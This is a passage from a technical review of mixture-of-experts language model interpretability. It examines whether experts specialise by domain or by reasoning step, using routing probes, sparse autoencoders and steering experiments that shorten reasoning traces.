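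This expert appears to keep mathematical notation well formed, which doesn't require following the mathematics. A researcher who only counted where it is active would probably call it a mathematics expert. Without this expert, the model would probably write malformed equations rather than wrong ones, although the paper doesn't test this.

To compare what experts receive with what they promote, Herbst and colleagues divided the vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens. P is the expert's distribution over clusters, Q is the average for the layer, and M is halfway between them. The specialisation score is

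S = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The score is 0 if the expert has the same mix of tokens as the layer and 1 if the two have no clusters in common. If the layer used four clusters equally and an expert used only one, it would score about 0.55. The researchers calculated the score once for the tokens an expert receives and once for those it promotes.

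| OLMoE expert | Where its output is largest | Received, 10 clusters | Received, 5,000 clusters | Promoted, 10 clusters | Promoted, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | LaTeX notation | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 | Fragments of names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

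Expert 17 receives nearly the same mix of tokens as the rest of its layer and stands out only in the tokens it promotes. Expert 59 mostly receives common words such as "and" and "of", so its input tokens don't reveal its subject, but it promotes terms such as "spell", "raid" and "class". Expert 60, by contrast, receives distinctive fragments such as "iy" and "aw" and promotes a wide range of other fragments. A description of an expert can score well and still be wrong. Expert 60's description as an expert on Asian and African names scored 0.88, but after a closer look the researchers concluded that it responds to letter patterns.

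In OLMoE's late layers, the scores for promoted tokens are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that the experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad subjects. But dividing clusters more finely tends to raise these scores for any expert. The coarse clusters also don't correspond to subjects. The paper's example at 10 clusters is a group of word stems, its example at 50 is three-digit numbers, and a cluster for economics appears only at 1,000. Expert 59 clearly has a subject, yet its scores rise the same way as the bracket-closing expert's. The argument for task experts therefore depends mainly on the descriptions and case studies.

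### One domain or many unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues doubt that one short description can fit an expert. A typical layer has between 8 and 128 experts, but text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions, so each expert has to handle several. Under their *Domain Specialisation Hypothesis*, the topics and constructions an expert handles would be related, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, and one subject would describe the expert. Under their *Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis*, they would be largely unrelated, and describing the expert would require a list.

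To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of features:

z = TopK(V(x − b) + c)

x̂ = U z + b

Here x is the hidden state and z is a much longer list of numbers, one per feature. TopK keeps the few largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training sets V, U, b and c to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. Since the network can use only a few features at a time, each tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a mention of an injury. For OLMoE, the autoencoder turns 2,048 numbers into 32,768 features, of which 32 are active on any token.

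They then estimated which features cause the router to select an expert. They defined the routing margin as the expert's score minus the k-th highest score among the other experts, where k is the number of experts the layer runs, so the margin is positive when the expert runs. If four experts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 and the layer runs two, expert 2 has a margin of 0.5 and expert 3 a margin of −0.5. They estimated how much the margin would fall without each feature, and favoured features that supported the expert mainly when it ran. They took the top 20 features for each expert, had a language model describe them, and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

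If an expert had a single domain, its 20 features should all be in one cluster, while unrelated features could occupy as many as 20. Features drawn at random from 50 equal clusters would occupy an average of 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 16.6 clusters. Each expert's features occupied an average of 10.8 clusters in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b.

These results rule out experts that each handle one narrow topic. They are weaker evidence against experts that specialise in broader domains, because mathematics alone could easily spread over several of the 50 clusters. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to only one expert, which might separate related features and raise the counts. However, the random baseline assumes clusters of equal size. Unequal clusters would lower it, so the experts may be closer to random than the comparison suggests.

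Expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, chosen at random, is an example of a mixed expert, with no obvious single subject. Its features include words for injuries such as "bruised", the names of electronic components, the ends of brand names, and punctuation in code, mathematics and legal citations.

Lasy and colleagues also checked routing on ten million tokens from 16 sources in The Pile. A few experts received a much higher proportion of code or scientific text than the data as a whole contained, but most received a mix of sources close to the average. The researchers acknowledge that these sources only roughly approximate the domains a router might distinguish.

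### Peak output and everyday use

In a test by Lasy and colleagues, descriptions produced with the method from *The Expert Strikes Back* scored only 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, these descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero. Lasy and colleagues' own longer descriptions, built from 45 features per expert, scored 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b.

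Part of the drop comes from a harder test, which has 15 positive and 85 negative snippets, so accepting every snippet scores 0.26 instead of 0.67. More importantly, the positive snippets include any in which the router selected the expert, not just those in which the expert's output was largest. Herbst and colleagues describe what an expert does when its output is largest, while Lasy and colleagues describe everything the router sends it. Both accounts could be right about the same expert. Expert 17 receives a very ordinary mix of tokens, as one would expect if its output is large in LaTeX and small on much of the rest.

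In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeekMoE, which runs 6 of 64 routed experts on each token, and found that very few experts handled over half of the routing. They then compared using all six selected experts with using only the one with the highest weight. The hidden states had a cosine similarity as high as 0.95 in some layers, and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, was only 5% higher with the single expert. They conclude that the other five contribute very little.

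The similarity figure is weak evidence for this, because both hidden states include the vector from before the experts ran. Suppose that vector has length 10, and the single expert's output and the combined output of all six each have length 2. Even if all three vectors were at right angles, the cosine similarity between the hidden states would be 100/104, or about 0.96. The perplexity figure is more convincing, although DeepSeekMoE's two shared experts may have made up for some of the loss.

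If one expert contributes most of a layer's output, an overlap measure that uses the router's weights is a better guide than a count of shared experts.

### Neurons within mixed experts

Zhou and colleagues asked whether subjects are easier to separate among neurons than among whole experts. They score the importance of a neuron in a sample of text as

I = ‖w‖ √(Σ (p a)²)

where a is the neuron's activation on a token, p is the router's weight for its expert, w is the vector that the neuron adds to the output when active, and the sum runs over all tokens. For each domain, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer.

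Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains and about 6% by chance. The division between domains is therefore much clearer among neurons than the evidence from whole experts suggests. But the neurons that mattered to only one domain were concentrated in a minority of experts. On average, the experts with an unusually high share of a given domain's neurons made up 13% to 23% of all experts and held 66% to 83% of that domain's exclusive neurons.

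Because the formula includes the router's weight, these results partly reflect the routing. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert ran, samples from the same domain still shared more neurons, but the correlation between an expert's neurons and its routing was weaker, with medians of 0.16 to 0.38. They also repeated the comparison with only tokens that occur in every domain, and most of the difference remained, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain it.

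The format of the text mattered too. With the subject or language held fixed, multiple-choice questions and text for generation shared only 35% of important neurons, while two samples in the same format shared 61% to 67%. Some neurons that seem specific to mathematics may therefore respond to the format in which mathematics usually appears. The cross-domain averages also combine chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, so they don't show how many important neurons mathematics and code share.

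An expert can perform different computations at different points in training, even while routing stays stable. Zhou and colleagues followed OLMoE and OpenMoE through pre-training and found periods in which at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts but the ranking of important neurons changed considerably. The correlation between the first and last rankings in pre-training was only 0.34 for OLMoE and 0.45 for OpenMoE.

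### Is the expert the right unit?

Herbst and colleagues report that individual neurons in experts have clearer meanings than those in ordinary feed-forward blocks. They trained probes on 12 models to detect 58 concepts, such as a LaTeX subscript or a function call, and found that a single neuron in a suitable expert was often enough. But they took the best result from 1,024 experts in OLMoE and from only 32 feed-forward blocks in a comparable model without experts. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

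*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports a related result in toy models with 100 features and ten experts. Experts that represented more features cleanly generally ran less often overall, but far more often when those features were present. Lasy and colleagues point out that an expert can represent features cleanly without having a single purpose. One expert could have separate neurons for bruises and for diodes, and the router could send it inputs about both.

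Expert 2 would appear in the logs for both mathematics and code because it handles punctuation in each, which weakens the case for inferring shared reasoning from high overlap. Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons. If mathematics and code each depended on 50 neurons in the same expert, they would share about three by chance (50 × 50 / 768), whereas sharing 45 would suggest a shared computation. The routing log would be identical in both cases.

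Low overlap is also weaker evidence of parallel reasoning than it seems. Lasy and colleagues could barely predict routing in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b from one feature per token (F1 of 0.19), but did well with 128 (0.73). Since routing depends on many features together, a model could represent checking the same way in mathematics and code and still send the two kinds of check to different experts because the surrounding notation differs. Those experts could be largely redundant.

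Lasy and colleagues suggest studying combinations of experts, or the paths that tokens take through successive layers. This would be more specific than counting single experts, but there are so many possible combinations that researchers would need a way to group similar ones. Lasy and colleagues also leave open whether routers group tokens because the tokens resemble each other or because they need the same operation. If they need the same operation, even an expert that handles both bruises and diodes might be doing the same thing to each, and overlap between domains would be better evidence of shared reasoning than these mixed descriptions suggest. If an expert seems to handle checking, comparing the tokens it promotes and the neurons it uses during checks in mathematics and in code would help show whether the computation is the same.

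## Whether routing follows the reasoning step

If an expert is used to check work in both mathematics and code, it should run more often during checking steps in both. Testing this requires reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working on a problem) from several domains, with the checking steps labelled. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng come closest to this design in *Routes of Reasoning*. They labelled each sentence in nearly 2,000 traces by its role in the reasoning, then tested whether routing predicts the label and whether the same experts are associated with the same role in different subjects.

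### Six labels from a language model

The traces come from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Wang and colleagues split them into sentences or clauses with a median length of 16 tokens, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to label each with its reasoning step. They gave GPT-5.5 the whole trace because the same equation can be a new result in one place and a repetition in another.

| Step | What the segment does | Signal phrases in GPT-5.5's instructions |
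|---|---|---|
| Planning | Proposes how to proceed | "Let's", "First, we need to" |
| Execution | Derives a new result | none |
| Restatement | Repeats the problem or an earlier result | none |
| Fact | Recalls a theorem, formula or definition | none |
| Reflection | Checks, questions or revises earlier work | "Hmm, wait", "This seems off" |
| Conclusion | States a result or signals that the work is done | "That's correct", "Done" |

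The reflection label mostly covers sentences that express doubt or judge earlier work, so much of the actual checking falls under other labels. In one problem about choosing soldiers, the model reached 225, wrote "Wait, is that all?" and "Let me check again", and then recalculated the combinations. The question is reflection, while "Let me check again" is planning because it announces the next step. The recalculation should count as execution, since the instructions assign anything that computes or derives to that label.

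*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), which describes the training of a reasoning model, divides reasoning differently, with separate labels for verification and backtracking and restatement placed under "other". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on a single judge and didn't measure its agreement with people. They say the hardest sentences to label are those that both express doubt and propose a check. Random labelling errors would weaken the measured link between steps and experts, but a judge that relied too heavily on stock phrases could create a false one.

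### Predicting the step from router scores

The first test used 330 traces, containing 78,955 labelled segments, on mathematics problems that ranged from grade-school exercises to the AIME competition. Wang and colleagues gave each token the label of its segment and trained a linear probe to predict that label from the router's 128 scores for the token. They tested the probe on problems left out of its training and scored it by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the six labels.

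The probe reached an average F1 of 0.608 across the six labels using scores from layer 12 alone. Always guessing the most common label scored only 0.096, partly because that guess gets zero on the other five labels. This average implies an F1 of about 0.58 on the most common label, which means the label covers about 40% of tokens and guessing it would be right about 40% of the time.

A probe on the full hidden state reached 0.658 at its best layer. Combining the router scores from nine layers gave 0.659, with 1,152 numbers per token instead of 2,048. So most of the linearly readable signal for the reasoning step is in the part of the hidden state that the router uses, which partly answers a question left open by the geometric account of routing.

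Wang and colleagues also trained a probe on the hidden states from the same nine layers, compressed to the same width by keeping only their main directions, and it scored 0.657. The router's scores thus seem to be about as informative as any other good summary of the hidden state, so they don't show that the router is specially tuned to reasoning steps. Attention also carries this kind of signal. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) trained a probe on each attention head to separate "linear" reasoning steps (roughly, those that move forward) from "non-linear" ones (those that double back). Some heads reached over 85% accuracy.

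### Why decodability is a low bar

A probe that can predict the reasoning step from routing shows that routing contains information about the step, but not that the model divides its experts by step. Nuriyev and Kulp found that most of the text can be recovered from expert choices alone, and GPT-5.5 assigned the step labels by reading the text. Routing must therefore contain a good deal of information about the labels, whether or not the experts are divided by step. A probe could probably also detect whether a sentence contains a comma, but that wouldn't show that the model organises its reasoning around commas.

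A more demanding test is whether routing predicts the step better than the words do. Wang and colleagues compared four sources of information about whole segments, giving each the same neighbouring context:

| Information given to the probe | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Routing | 0.709 |
| Input embeddings (token vectors before any layer has processed them) | 0.624 |
| Word counts, with rarer words weighted more heavily | 0.566 |
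| Position in the trace | 0.124 |

These scores aren't comparable with the 0.608 for single tokens, because a whole segment gives the probe much more to work with.

Routing clearly beats both word-based probes, so it carries more information than a list of the words. But by layer 12 the model has used attention to combine words with their context, which neither baseline does. A small language model that read each segment in context would be a stronger baseline and might well match routing. Since GPT-5.5 worked from the text alone, the comparison can only show that routing goes beyond simple word statistics.

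The second control tests whether the signal comes only from opening words such as "Wait". In segments of at least six tokens, routing scored 0.693 on the whole segment, 0.626 on the first five tokens and 0.677 on the remainder. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal isn't confined to the opening. However, attention has already carried information about "Wait" into the hidden states of later tokens, so ignoring the first five tokens doesn't remove their influence. In a related test, routing on a segment's last token alone scored 0.702, almost as high as the average over all its tokens (0.708). A cleaner control would delete the opening words from the text and run the model again.

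Chen, Yu and colleagues also found, using a different method, that the words don't fully determine routing. They compared rollouts from gpt-oss at the fixed marker that opens the final answer. Routing there still separated low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, with fewer than 1% of nearest neighbours coming from a different setting. But routing can also identify the problem, as their result for a Qwen model showed, so a probe trained and tested on mathematics could use cues that are informative only in mathematics.

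A property that routing encodes well may still have little to do with what the experts change. Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) note in *RouteVerify* that routing can be used to distinguish correct reasoning steps from wrong ones. But when they swapped internal activations between solutions, the effect on the model's verdict rarely depended on whether the step they came from was correct.

### The same experts across six datasets

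The cross-domain test addresses more directly whether reasoning is shared across domains. Wang and colleagues collected 330 Qwen3-30B-A3B traces from each of six sources: the mathematics mixture from the first test, MATH500 (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The same model generated all 1,980 traces, so differences between models don't affect the comparison.

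Each expert's risk difference is its selection frequency during a reasoning step minus its overall selection frequency in the dataset. The 128 risk differences in a layer form a profile for that step in that dataset. If reasoning is shared across domains, the profile for reflection in mathematics should resemble the one for reflection in code.

In layer 12, profiles for the same step in different datasets had an average correlation of 0.729, while profiles for different steps had an average of −0.107. Each profile is a deviation from its dataset's overall routing, so a dataset's six profiles, weighted by how common each step is, must average to zero. With six equally common steps and profiles of similar size, this alone would produce an average correlation of −0.2 within a dataset, so the negative value doesn't mean that different steps use opposite experts. Wang and colleagues chose layer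 12 because the gap between the two correlations was largest there, but layers 24 and 36 were nearly tied with it, so the result doesn't depend much on that choice.

The top-ten Jaccard overlap mentioned earlier, 0.511 compared with 0.202 for shuffled labels, means that two datasets share about 6.8 of a step's top ten experts instead of 3.4. For planning, reflection and conclusion, six of the top ten experts were the same in all six datasets. The popularity of some experts can't easily explain this. If each top ten were drawn at random from a pool of 30 popular experts, two datasets would share about as many experts as they do with shuffled labels, but all six would share only 0.04 on average.

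Each of these sets of ten experts also receives between 15% and 23% of the layer's routing weight, compared with about 8% if all 128 experts were used equally.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether they could use experts chosen on one dataset to find the same step in another. For example, they took a step's top ten experts in MATH500 and ranked the segments of LiveCodeBench by how often those ten ran. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random segment of the right step ranks above a random segment of any other step (0.5 by chance).

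In layer 36, the average AUC was 0.768 over all 180 combinations of source, target and step. Reflection reached 0.863, conclusion 0.811, restatement 0.745 and execution only 0.631. The paper doesn't give figures for planning and fact, but the average implies a mean of about 0.78 for the two. Without the first five tokens of each segment, the average AUC was 0.725 overall and 0.722 between different domains.

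A trained classifier's performance fell more on other domains. It predicted the reasoning step from how often each expert ran in four layers, and scored a macro-F1 of 0.701 on new traces from the same dataset and 0.561 on other domains. So only part of the relationship between routing and reasoning step holds across domains. Part of the drop could come from differences in vocabulary, differences in the mix of steps, or experts that serve a step in only one domain.

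All these averages combine close and distant pairs of subjects. Two of the six datasets are mathematics, and MMLU-Pro covers some of the same sciences as GPQA. Only one dataset is code, so 10 of the 30 directed pairs involve it, and the paper gives no separate result for mathematics and code. Even CommonsenseQA, the dataset closest to ordinary prose, consists of multiple-choice questions.

### Shared checking or shared phrases

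Taken at face value, the transfer results suggest that a model uses much the same experts to check its work in every subject, but that the experts it uses to derive results depend more on the subject. This is plausible because checking whether an answer meets a problem's conditions is similar in algebra and programming, whereas simplifying a fraction has little in common with tracing a loop.

The results also count against the strict forms of the other two hypotheses. If the subject completely shut off the reflection experts in code, or if code had an entirely separate set, the same six experts couldn't be in the top ten for both mathematics and code. Partial gating remains possible, because rankings and correlations don't measure the size of the effect. An expert could run 30 percentage points more often than usual during reflection in mathematics and only 5 points more often in code, and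 still rank in the top ten for both.

But the results would come out in the same order if the experts responded to phrases. Qwen3-30B-A3B tends to express doubt with "Wait" and "let me check" in any subject, while its derivations use the subject's own vocabulary. The three steps for which six experts recur in every dataset are also the only three for which GPT-5.5's instructions list signal phrases. In the standing committee study, the committee experts also responded to words such as "Suppose" across domains, although the model was only reading exam questions.

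The labels allow a rough estimate of how far phrases could go. After a pilot on 20 traces, Wang and colleagues revised the definitions so that GPT-5.5 wouldn't label a segment as reflection just because of its opening words. In the final labels, 29% of reflection segments contain no marker of doubt, and 13% of execution segments do contain one. A detector that did nothing but spot such markers would therefore separate reflection from execution with an AUC of

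(0.71 + 0.87) / 2 = 0.79

The experts' score of 0.863 is higher, but it comes from the different task of separating reflection from all five other steps, mostly in other datasets. A phrase detector could still probably come close to that score.

This matters less if the phrase and the reasoning step are closely tied. Writing "Wait" may be how the model begins a check, so an expert that responds to "Wait" would have some part in checking. But the expert might equally handle the punctuation and sentence structure that follow an interjection. The data already contain reflection segments with no marker of doubt and execution segments with one, so a researcher could compare the two groups to test these explanations. If the reflection experts ran more often in the first group, in code as well as in mathematics, the phrase explanation would be much weaker.

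The low figure for execution is also hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues don't report how well the ten execution experts identify execution in the dataset used to choose them. If the score there were only 0.65, the experts would be poor at identifying execution even in that dataset, and the transfer score of 0.631 would be little evidence of a difference between domains. Execution covers everything from adding two numbers to deducing what a function returns, so ten experts may be too few to capture it even within one subject.

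Another complication is that the labels count recalculation as execution, the step that transferred worst. So even if the reflection experts do more than respond to phrases, the experiment mainly shows that the model shares experts for doubting and evaluating results. It doesn't settle whether the model also shares the experts that carry out a check.

### Other studies of routing during reasoning

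No other study appears to have repeated the cross-domain test. A few have used other methods to look for reasoning steps in routing, mostly within one domain.

The earliest evidence comes from Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, an earlier version of their study of word senses. They collected 100 steps of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in a simulated laboratory, where the model had to tune crystals to start a reactor, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states in layer 7. One feature was active on "Wait", "probably", "fail" and "attempt", and these tokens often went to the same few experts. The researchers conclude that experts specialise by thought process.

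The evidence is weak. Two of those experts, 89 and 138, were also strongly associated with "reactor" and "microscope", so they may just have been heavily used throughout the task. Tokens that share a feature also have partly similar hidden states, so some overlap in routing is expected. *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, a 2025 paper on steering reasoning models, relies even more on particular tokens, because it selects experts by how often they are active alongside markers of thinking.

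Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide stronger support in *Beyond the Trace*. They decomposed expert use in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, at 347,000 positions in solutions to competition mathematics, into eight groups of experts that tend to run together. One group was most distinctively active around "But", "Now", "Wait" and "Alternatively", words with which the model often changes course. Others corresponded to algebraic symbols, inequalities and modal verbs such as "might" and "cannot". The analysis found the group for changing course without using step labels or having a judge define it in advance, though several of the eight groups clearly follow token type.

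They also measured how much routing explains beyond the words themselves. They built 64 scales from the hidden states, each for a concept such as caution or constraint, and averaged the model's readings on each scale over each rollout. They then removed whatever the rollout's word counts and length could predict. Routing explained about 8% of the remaining variation, compared with 1% to 2% when they swapped the routing between rollouts for the same problem, so its contribution is real but small. Chen, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the scales' activity on words like "Wait" largely overlaps with the model's predictions for the next word.

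*Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) compares the thinking and answering phases of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 878 requests to translate C++ programs into Python. The model used much of its expert pool while thinking and left more experts idle while writing the answer. This could reflect different kinds of processing, but it could also reflect different types of token, since the answer is a Python program and the thinking presumably contains a good deal of English.

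### Is the step or the domain the larger influence?

The risk difference removes each dataset's average routing before comparing the steps, which helps find experts associated with a step but also removes the effect of the domain. For example, an expert might run on 50% of mathematics tokens and 10% of code tokens, with both rates 5 percentage points higher during reflection. Its risk difference for reflection would be 0.05 in both domains, even though the domain changes its use by 40 percentage points and the step by only 5. If most experts were like this, a model could have highly consistent step profiles across domains while its routing depended mainly on the domain.

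Two studies give a rough hint that expert use differs less between neighbouring stages of reasoning than between domains. In *SAEM*, a system for running large models with limited memory, Zhang, Gao and Mitra (2026) split Qwen3-30B-A3B's reasoning into stages wherever it used a transition such as "Alternatively", and compared expert use in neighbouring stages. The average cosine similarity was between 0.90 and 0.92 on three sets of mathematics and science problems. The isolation score that Wang, Lu and colleagues reported for mathematics in a reasoning model of the same size implies an average similarity of only 0.45 between mathematics and other domains.

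This suggests that a change of subject alters routing more than a new stage of reasoning does. However, neighbouring stages address the same problem, so they share much of their vocabulary. A typical stage is also 271 tokens long, enough to include planning, execution and reflection, which would hide most of the differences between steps.

The traces from *Routes of Reasoning* could settle the matter for one model, because they cover all six steps in all six datasets. For each expert, one could split the selection frequency into four parts:

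p(e | b, d) = average + effect of domain d + effect of step b + interaction of b and d

Shared reasoning predicts a large step effect and a small interaction between step and domain, whatever the size of the domain effect. Domain-gated and parallel reasoning both predict a large interaction.

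## What happens when routing is changed by hand

Selection frequencies show when an expert runs but not what it does, however finely a researcher divides them up. An expert could run during every check without doing any of the checking. For example, attention heads may already have compared the two results, and the router may then select an expert that helps produce the word "correct" or end the sentence. Conversely, an expert that runs equally often during every step could do the checking with neurons that are active only during checks.

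Changing the routing and measuring the effect on the output is a more direct test, but the results can be hard to interpret. When a researcher disables an expert, the router replaces it with the next-highest-scoring one. In the four-expert example with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, disabling expert 1 leaves experts 2 and 3 running, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. If the output doesn't change, expert 1 may have been irrelevant, or expert 3 may have been a good substitute. If the output gets worse, the cause may just be the loss of the layer's most heavily weighted expert, as in the standing committee experiment. Researchers therefore need to compare the effect with that of disabling other experts that run about as often.

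### Suppressing experts to shorten reasoning

Reasoning models often reach the right answer early and then keep checking it. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues tried to reduce this by changing the routing of experts they had associated with particular reasoning steps. Their rule converts the router's scores z into log-probabilities and then overwrites the values of the chosen experts:

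s = log softmax(z)

new sᵢ = max(s) + ε, to force expert i on

new sᵢ = min(s) − ε, to disable expert i

Here ε is a positive margin. The model then selects experts and calculates their weights as usual, and any shared experts keep running.

In the four-expert example, the log-probabilities are about −0.50, −1.50, −2.00 and −3.50. Forcing expert 4 on raises its log-probability from −3.50 to just above −0.50 if ε is small. Experts 1 and 4 then run together, each with about half the weight, although the router had given expert 4 a probability of only 0.03. Forcing an expert on this way therefore gives it the largest weight in the layer, or a tie for the largest. That much weight could do harm even if the expert is suited to the task, which makes it harder to test for domain-gated reasoning by forcing experts on.

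The researchers tested four models on competition mathematics (MATH500 and AIME 2026), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and cryptography (AICrypto). The table shows the change in generated tokens and, in brackets, the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2026 | GPQA-Diamond | AICrypto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | −32.2% (0.0) | −24.9% (+2.2) | −21.2% (−0.5) | −44.9% (+2.2) |
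| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −23.1% (+0.6) | −22.0% (+2.1) | −19.8% (−0.3) | −30.0% (+1.0) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −62.4% (+0.4) | −18.6% (0.0) | −23.9% (+1.5) | −63.3% (+0.5) |
| gpt-oss-120b | −33.3% (+1.1) | −30.9% (+3.3) | −37.6% (+0.5) | −56.0% (+0.5) |

The edit reduced the number of tokens by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. An instruction to reason concisely saved fewer tokens than the edit in all 16 settings. Applying the same edit to an equal number of random experts lengthened the output in 14 of the 16 settings and often lowered accuracy.

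So the choice of experts matters, but the random control is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues compared many configurations on development problems and kept the best. They did not select the random sets this way, and matched them to the winner only in size and direction. A stricter control would use the best of an equal number of random sets, drawn from experts that run equally often. The search probably does not explain the whole difference, but it could explain part of it.

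Because the researchers chose a configuration for each benchmark, the results don't show that one set of experts works in every domain. For two of the benchmarks, however, they chose experts using another dataset. They used questions from MMLU-Pro to choose experts for GPQA-Diamond, and their development problems for MATH500 to choose experts for AICrypto. Edits chosen on competition mathematics shortened answers about cryptography by 30% to 63%. This is some evidence of transfer, but cryptography is a mathematical subject, and none of the four benchmarks involves programming.

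### What the "planning" experts do

Every configuration that Wang and colleagues selected suppressed planning experts, which is surprising because the unnecessary output seems to come from checking. The researchers compared suppressing different types of expert on 100 MATH500 problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Suppressing 200 planning experts, out of 6,144 experts across all layers, shortened the output by 22%. Suppressing reflection experts lengthened it by 5%, and suppressing restatement experts by 1%. Suppressing execution experts lengthened it by 52% or, with stronger suppression, reduced accuracy to 40%.

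The problem about choosing soldiers shows what changed, though each condition was run only once. Without steering, the output contained seven expressions of doubt and four rounds of checking after the answer. With 100 reflection experts suppressed, expressions of doubt fell to three and planning sentences rose from 10 to 15, but there were still four rounds of checking. With 200 planning experts suppressed, there were two rounds.

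Reflection experts transferred best between datasets, but here they seem to affect how often the model expresses doubt more than how often it checks its work. This fits the suspicion that they respond largely to phrases such as "Wait". Execution experts transferred worst, but suppressing them clearly impaired the model. With 30 suppressed, it reached its answer at sentence 64 instead of 31 because it had trouble with simple arithmetic, and with 100 suppressed, it repeated a wrong multiplication until it ran out of tokens. Evidently, we can't judge how much a reasoning step depends on certain experts from how reliably they mark that step across subjects.

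Wang and colleagues then looked at when the suppression takes effect. Three of the models first reached an answer after a median of 8% to 21% of the trace, and 82% to 88% of their planning sentences came after that point. They split Qwen3.6's traces at the first answer and steered only the part before it or only the part after it. Steering only before the first answer changed little, as the model reached that answer after 422 tokens instead of 441. Steering only after it shortened the output as much as steering the whole trace.

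It also raised accuracy from 84% to 97%, but there is reason to be cautious about that gain, because accuracy on the full MATH500 benchmark rose by only 0.4 points. This experiment had a limit of 16,384 tokens, whereas the main one allowed another 4,096 for the final answer, so some unsteered runs may have hit the limit before giving a final answer.

In another test, the researchers took 314 points after the first answer in Qwen3.6's traces, went back about 16 tokens, and generated the next 170 or so twice with the same random seed, once with normal routing and once with the planning experts suppressed. They used keywords to classify the first plan in each continuation. Normal routing produced 23 plans to wrap up the answer and 23 to open a new approach, while suppression produced 68 and 11. When the researchers suppressed the experts only briefly, there were still more plans to wrap up than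 to open a new approach (43 to 21), but the model rarely stopped thinking any sooner.

The model therefore still plans without its "planning experts", but it makes different plans. These experts may make the model more likely to reopen a question, or they may only promote words such as "Alternatively". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an expert's association with a step doesn't establish what the expert controls, and they report that forcing the model to use the experts associated with a step didn't reliably improve accuracy.

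### Amplifying two experts

*Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* describes a method called RICE, which selects experts without labelling any reasoning steps. It measures how strongly an expert is associated with a marker token:

PMI = log₂ [ p(expert | marker) / p(expert) ]

nPMI = PMI / (−log₂ p(expert and marker))

Suppose a model writes 9,000 tokens on each of 30 problems, and each response contains one marker that opens the reasoning. An expert that runs on all 30 markers and on 3% of tokens overall has a PMI with the marker of log₂(1/0.03), or 5.06. The marker and the expert occur together on one token in 9,000, so the nPMI is 5.06/13.14, or about 0.39. An expert that ran on all the markers and no other tokens would have an nPMI of 1.

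RICE takes an expert's nPMI for the opening marker and subtracts its nPMI for the closing marker and for the word "Alternatively". This favours experts that are active when reasoning begins but not when the model ends it or changes its approach. The opening marker occurs once per response, always in the same position, so an expert that only handles response formatting could score just as highly.

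The researchers found the two highest-scoring experts for DeepSeek-R1 on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and multiplied their weights by 64 whenever the router selected them. Correct answers rose from 22 to 25. AIME 2025 is the better test, because they had chosen the multiplier on the AIME 2024 problems. Correct answers rose from 19 to 22 on that test. Qwen3-235B, with its own pair of experts, stayed at 26 on AIME 2024 and went from 20 to 22 on AIME 2025.

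These gains were measured with one answer per problem. When the researchers sampled 16 answers per problem, both models' average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on AIME 2024 and fell by about one point on AIME 2025. They suggest that random sampling dilutes the effect. But Qwen3-235B without steering scored 66.7% on AIME 2025 with single answers and 82.7% with sampled ones, so a difference of two or three problems between single runs could easily be noise.

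The multiplication also increases the layer's total weight. If an expert has a weight of 0.1, multiplying it by 64 gives 6.4, and the layer's weights then add up to 7.3 instead of 1. When the researchers rescaled the weights to add up to 1 again, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on AIME 2025 was no higher than without steering. The original gain, if it was real, may therefore have depended on making the layer's output larger rather than on giving the two experts a larger share of it.

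The study also tests across subjects, using science questions from GPQA-Diamond. The table gives DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with experts chosen on each subject. Mathematics and physics share a row because choosing on either subject gave the same two experts.

| Experts chosen on | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no steering) | 73.3% | 91.9% | 49.5% | 79.0% |
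| Mathematics or physics | 83.3% | 89.5% | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Chemistry | 80.0% | 95.4% | 52.7% | 68.4% |
| Biology | 73.3% | 93.0% | 47.3% | 73.9% |

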